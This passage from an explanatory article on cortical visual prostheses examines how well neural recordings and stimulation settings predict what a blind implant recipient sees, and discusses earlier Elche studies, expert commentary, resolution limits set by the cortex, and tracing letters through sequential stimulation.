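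The reports contain errors. A person may answer yes on a hunch, or may mistake a spontaneous phosphene for one that the current caused, as the first Elche participant initially did. UC Santa Barbara does not say whether the man had sham trials, or whether he described shapes in words, by drawing or on a scale. Inconsistent answers limit how accurately any model can predict his reports. If he answered at random on a fifth of the yes-or-no trials, even a perfect model of his vision would disagree with him on about a tenth of all yes-or-no trials.

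### Comparing recordings with settings

To make this kind of comparison, researchers use trials for which they have the stimulation pattern *s*, the evoked response *r* and the answer *y*. They train one predictor to get *y* from *s* and another to get *y* from *r*, then test both on trials they held back. They also need a baseline for the scores, because if the man saw a phosphene on 80% of trials, a predictor that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time.

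The predictor that uses the stimulation settings and the one that uses the recordings should be equally flexible. Suppose that either of two electrodes produces a phosphene alone, but that together they excite inhibitory cells and the participant sees nothing. A predictor that adds a fixed weight for each active electrode and predicts a phosphene when the total exceeds a positive threshold cannot represent this, because if each weight exceeds the threshold, so does their sum. A single recording channel that is active in the first two cases and quiet in the third would be enough to predict his answers. The recordings would then predict better only because the cortex had already combined the currents, and a deep network given the settings might do just as well. UC Santa Barbara does not describe the predictors that the team compared.

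A predictor based only on the settings, however flexible, cannot distinguish between trials with identical settings. In the experiment by Fernández and colleagues, for example, the participant saw only the last four of ten identical stimuli. Such a predictor must give the same answer for all ten, so it can be right at most six times. A predictor based on the recordings could do better, because neural firing rose more on the four trials in which the participant saw the stimulus.

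Unlike the settings, the recordings reflect both the cortex's state when the current arrived and chance events during the trial. In an invented example, the cortex is in a favourable state on 50 of 100 trials with the same settings. The man sees a phosphene on 40 of those 50 trials and on 10 of the 50 unfavourable ones. Predictions based on the settings alone would be correct on 50 trials. Adding the pre-stimulus activity would raise this to 80 if it reveals the state. The evoked response, which also reflects the chance events, might raise it to 95.

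### Predicting a percept before stimulation

A device cannot use the evoked response to choose the current that evokes it. In the example, the 95 correct predictions would come too late. The forward model offers a way to predict the percept in advance, by putting a predicted response in place of the recorded one:

*ŷ* = *h*(*f*(*s*, *b*))

The optimizer could then search for the stimulation pattern whose predicted percept is closest to the one the researchers want, and no one would have to specify a target response. But the forward model computes its prediction from *s* and *b* alone, so it cannot add information about chance events that have not yet happened, and the best possible score in the example would be 80. How useful the recordings are for choosing currents therefore depends on how much of their advantage comes from the cortex's state rather than chance.

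The forward model predicts an average response, which can also make *h*'s predictions wrong. For example, a pattern might evoke either no extra spikes or ten, equally often, when the man sees a phosphene only above eight. Given the average of five, *h* will predict that he sees nothing, although he sees a phosphene half the time. Researchers can reduce this problem by training *h* on the forward model's predictions as well as on recordings.

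UC Santa Barbara writes that the deep-learning model "helped to predict what the participant perceived", but the result the university describes in detail concerns activity recorded after stimulation. Its computer science department states this timing explicitly. Neither account describes a test in which the team, before delivering the current, used the forward model's output to predict what the participant would see.

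Recordings could still be useful after stimulation. A prosthesis might detect that a stimulus had probably gone unseen and repeat it with more current. It could also use the recorded responses to calibrate its electrodes.

### Does the recorded activity cause the percept?

Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, describe electrical stimulation as a way to test directly what neurons in the visual cortex contribute to perception. If phosphenes follow real stimuli and rarely follow sham ones, the current causes them, but the activity recorded on the 96 channels may not. The current also drives neurons beyond the array's reach, and the percept might depend on those instead. The recorded activity would then still predict what the man sees, because both would result from the same current.

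Some of the recorded activity might even result from the participant noticing the phosphene, rather than help cause him to see it. Later areas send signals back to the early visual cortex, and the recordings could include their effects if the team measured activity for long enough after stimulation. This is less likely for activity from the first few milliseconds.

Different stimulation patterns can evoke the same response, which complicates the inverse network's task but makes a better test possible. Researchers could find two such patterns and ask whether the man sees the same thing with both. If he does, and if he sees something else when the response changes, his vision probably depends on the recorded activity or on something that closely follows it. If the two patterns look different to him, the array is missing something important. The more consistent percepts under model control are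 weaker evidence for this link, because those patterns also used less current, which could by itself have made the percepts more consistent.

### Two volunteers in an earlier study

The Elche group had already linked recordings to perception in *Neural correlates of phosphene perception in blind individuals*, which Fabrizio Grani, Eduardo Fernández and others published in *Science Advances* in November 2025. Neuroscience News reprints the abstract in *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality*. The researchers implanted a 100-electrode array in the visual cortex of each of two blind volunteers, stimulated the cortex through some of the electrodes and recorded the activity around them. A surgical robot helped insert each 4 mm wide array through an opening of 8 to 10 mm.

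The experiments concerned three aspects of perception, which researchers discuss in Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025):

| Question | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person see a phosphene? | Both | Neural activity was higher on trials when they did |
| How bright was it? | One | Higher pulse frequency or longer stimulation made it brighter, and activity was related to brightness |
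| Did two stimuli produce one phosphene or two? | Both | They saw two when about 300 ms separated the stimuli, and activity was related to the number they saw |

The 300 ms interval is close to what the group found in its 2021 participant and would allow only about three separate flashes per second.

The abstract gives no accuracy figure for its conclusion that recorded activity can accurately predict "subjective visual experience". The relationships in the table also need careful reading, because more current makes neurons fire more and makes a phosphene easier to see. Activity and detection would therefore rise together even if the recordings added no predictive information beyond the stimulation settings. The *Neuron* study addresses this by comparing recordings with settings, and it extends the work to combinations of electrodes and to shape, size and colour. It may not be a fully independent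 confirmation, since it is unclear from the 2025 abstract and the universities' accounts whether the man was also one of the two earlier volunteers.

John Pezaris, who studies visual prostheses at Massachusetts General Hospital and declared no conflict of interest, called the 2025 work a significant step forward. He told Science Media Centre Spain that it appeared to have solved the problems of calibrating an electrode objectively and automating this for thousands of them. At the pace of the group's manual threshold search in 2021, calibrating 1,000 electrodes would take between three and a half and just over five hours. A computer could instead raise the current until the recorded activity reached a level that usually accompanies a phosphene, once someone had established that level from a patient's reports.

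Pezaris also noted that the study had only two patients, whose results differed somewhat, and that the implants stayed in for six months, too short a time to show how scarring affects electrodes over years. He said a single array would give something like blurry vision through a small tube. He added that the study examined individual phosphenes, not shapes or scenes, whereas Miguel Hernández University announced that the volunteers recognised complex patterns, movements and some letters. On real-time adaptation, the abstract mentions only the potential for using neural activity to control perception, a more cautious claim than the university's.

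The other three commentators had ties to the group. Antonio Lozano works in the group and Fernández co-supervised his doctorate, though he was elsewhere during the experiments. He called the results very clear and robust, but wanted to see them repeated in more people. Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh has written papers with Fernández and co-founded a neurotechnology company. She pointed out that automatic calibration could find the lowest useful current, which matters because excessive stimulation can cause seizures. Chris Klink, whose laboratory in the Netherlands collaborates with Fernández's, said that a patient would see a long series of meaningless flashes while the computer calibrated the electrodes, a practical difficulty that the paper hardly discusses.

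### Limits set by the cortex

Better control might not produce a sharper picture. Fine and Boynton argue this with a simulated patient, which computes a phosphene from the stimulation settings and the electrode's position. It first converts the pulses into the strength of the neural response over time, allowing for the short period after a spike when neurons respond less and for an upper limit on brightness. Each neuron has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field where light makes it respond. The simulation adds up the receptive fields of the neurons near the electrode, weighting each by the strength of stimulation at that neuron's location.

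Apart from an adjustment for each electrode's sensitivity, the simulation uses the same constants for every experiment. Its predictions correlated with patients' results at 0.80 for how thresholds change with pulse width, 0.77 for how they change with pulse frequency, 0.77 for brightness and 0.83 for size. Stimulation settings can therefore predict perception quite well when an experiment varies them widely, as the brightness experiment did with currents from 0.2 to 5 milliamperes. The correlation for brightness still leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and the simulation does not account for resting activity.

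The argument about sharpness depends on two measurements that change with *x*, the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees. As *x* increases, receptive field size grows, following about 0.16 + 0.08*x* degrees in the simulation, and the cortex devoted to each degree shrinks, following 15/(*x* + 0.5) millimetres. Multiplying the two gives the distance between electrodes whose phosphenes are one receptive-field width apart.

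| Distance from centre of gaze | Receptive-field size | Cortex per degree | Electrode spacing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.16° | 30 mm | 4.8 mm |
| 5° | 0.56° | 2.7 mm | 1.5 mm |
| 10° | 0.96° | 1.4 mm | 1.4 mm |

At 5°, neighbouring electrodes in a Utah array, 0.4 mm apart, would produce phosphenes about half a degree wide with centres 0.15° apart. An array 3.6 mm across with 96 electrodes would have room for only about nine distinct positions. The table also explains one of Fine and Boynton's more surprising recommendations, to place electrodes farther apart in the cortex that serves central vision. Making electrodes smaller would not help much, because stimulating a patch less than about a quarter of a millimetre in radius mostly makes a phosphene elongated or irregular rather than smaller.

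Some results from Elche seem to conflict with this. The 2021 study found that electrodes 0.4 mm apart could produce separate percepts, which *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* cites as a sign of high spatial resolution. But when the researchers stimulated two electrodes together, the woman usually saw a single phosphene, which fits the simulation. The scattered positions she reported for single electrodes do not fit the simulation's smooth map, unless errors in her reports account for them. Her array also lay near the border between V1 and V2, and the simulation covers only V1.

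Fine and Boynton's limit applies to electrodes that activate whole groups of neurons. Normal vision resolves details much finer than a receptive field because the brain compares the responses of many neurons with different preferences. Fine and Boynton estimate that producing a true point of light would require stimulating hundreds or thousands of neurons appropriately. A device that could select individual neurons might do better. The *Neuron* team's method cannot select them, since each of its 96 channels combines the activity of many cells. Two responses could match on every channel and still involve different neurons, so matching the target more accurately would not necessarily produce a more detailed image. For now, it makes sense to choose targets for images with no detail smaller than a phosphene.

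### Tracing a shape over time

Researchers can also convey a shape by tracing it over time. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) stimulated electrodes on the surface of the cortex one after another, so that the moving phosphene drew a letter, much like a finger drawing on someone's palm. By dividing current between two neighbouring electrodes, they could also create a phosphene between the two that the electrodes produced separately. A blind participant compared one sequence to a line being drawn.

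The participants recognised these shapes without training. A blind person with five stimulated electrodes correctly named 14 of 15 sequences chosen from a set of five. Another, with six electrodes, named 37 of 40 from a set of four. A sighted patient, who had electrodes in place before epilepsy surgery, identified 15 of 23 (65%); guessing would give 25%. The study's headline rate of 86 forms per minute comes from an easier task, telling a line drawn upwards from one drawn downwards. One blind participant did this correctly on 26 of 30 trials. The same person was right on 33 of 36 trials when there were three possible forms, shown at 30 per minute.

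When the researchers stimulated the electrodes all at once, nobody saw a recognisable letter. In one case, five electrodes that should have produced five phosphenes produced two large ones. Beauchamp and colleagues attribute the failure to phosphenes merging in this way. *Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex* (2022) supports part of that explanation. It found that a model of how activity spreads across the early visual cortex can predict the number of phosphenes, although smaller effects remain. Participants could use the patterns to make simple discriminations but did not see recognisable forms.

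Fine and Boynton instead suggest that the main difficulty is grouping, meaning that the brain does not join simultaneous phosphenes into one object. Their simulation contains no interactions between electrodes, yet its letters are unreadable when all the electrodes are on at once and readable when they turn on in sequence. A forward model that learns interactions, as in the *Neuron* team's approach, could help to keep phosphenes from merging. But if grouping is the problem, a person could see every phosphene in the right place and still not recognise the letter.

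The woman in the 2021 Elche study did learn to recognise several letters from simultaneous stimulation, though only after much trial and error. Her electrodes penetrated the cortex, so results from surface electrodes may not carry over to penetrating ones. Sequential stimulation may also work with penetrating electrodes. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes an experiment with 1,024 electrodes in monkeys, in which sequential stimulation conveyed the direction of motion with 70–80% accuracy. There is also a commercial interest behind the evidence for tracing letters. Three of Beauchamp's team, including the senior author, received research funding from a prosthesis manufacturer, and there is a provisional patent application for steering current along a path.

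Smooth motion may not be necessary for identifying letters. The first blind participant's device needed about two seconds per electrode, so the participant saw separate phosphenes over roughly ten seconds and still identified the letters.

### Choosing a target for a wanted image

If shapes work best as sequences, a method such as the optimizer has to find a stimulation pattern for each of a series of target responses, *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on. After the first stimulus, the cortex is no longer at rest. If the forward model was trained on widely spaced trials, its training data may include few examples of the activity that a previous stimulus leaves behind, and a fast sequence allows little time to record that activity before the next stimulus. Researchers could train the model on short sequences, or leave longer gaps between stimuli, which would make each letter take longer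 to present.

Each target still has to correspond to something the participant sees. Most simply, researchers could use the response from a trial on which he reported the desired phosphene as the target, and adapt the currents to the cortex's present state. Averaging the responses from several such trials would reduce chance variation, but the average may not produce the phosphene if different responses lead to the same percept. For example, if responses of (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two channels both produce a spot on the left, their average, (5, 5), might produce nothing.

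To arrange phosphenes into a shape, researchers also need to know where each one appears, and asking the patient about every electrode takes a long time. *Large-scale mapping of artificial perceptions for neuroprostheses* (Lozano, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Fernández also co-authored, used spontaneous neural activity to map phosphene locations in macaque and human visual cortex. Such a map could narrow down the candidates before the patient checks a few of them.

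When nobody has yet reported a percept, the target has to come from a model. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* presents a simulator that lets a computer use gradient-based optimization to adjust stimulation until the simulated phosphenes resemble a chosen image. EPFL's researchers have the more ambitious aim of using AI models to predict where stimulation would evoke faces and particular objects. Both approaches can start from a picture, but a model built from general knowledge of vision may not match one person's cortex, and only that person's reports can reveal the mismatch.

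The images can be simple. Laws reports that the wireless implant now in three patients will not let them recognise faces, read or give up a cane, and that its developers want it to support visually guided tasks. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that blind users of another device, with 60 electrodes, could locate fist-sized objects and detect a moving bar. Targets for tasks like these would need to convey only a position or a direction of movement, which takes far fewer distinct phosphenes than a picture.
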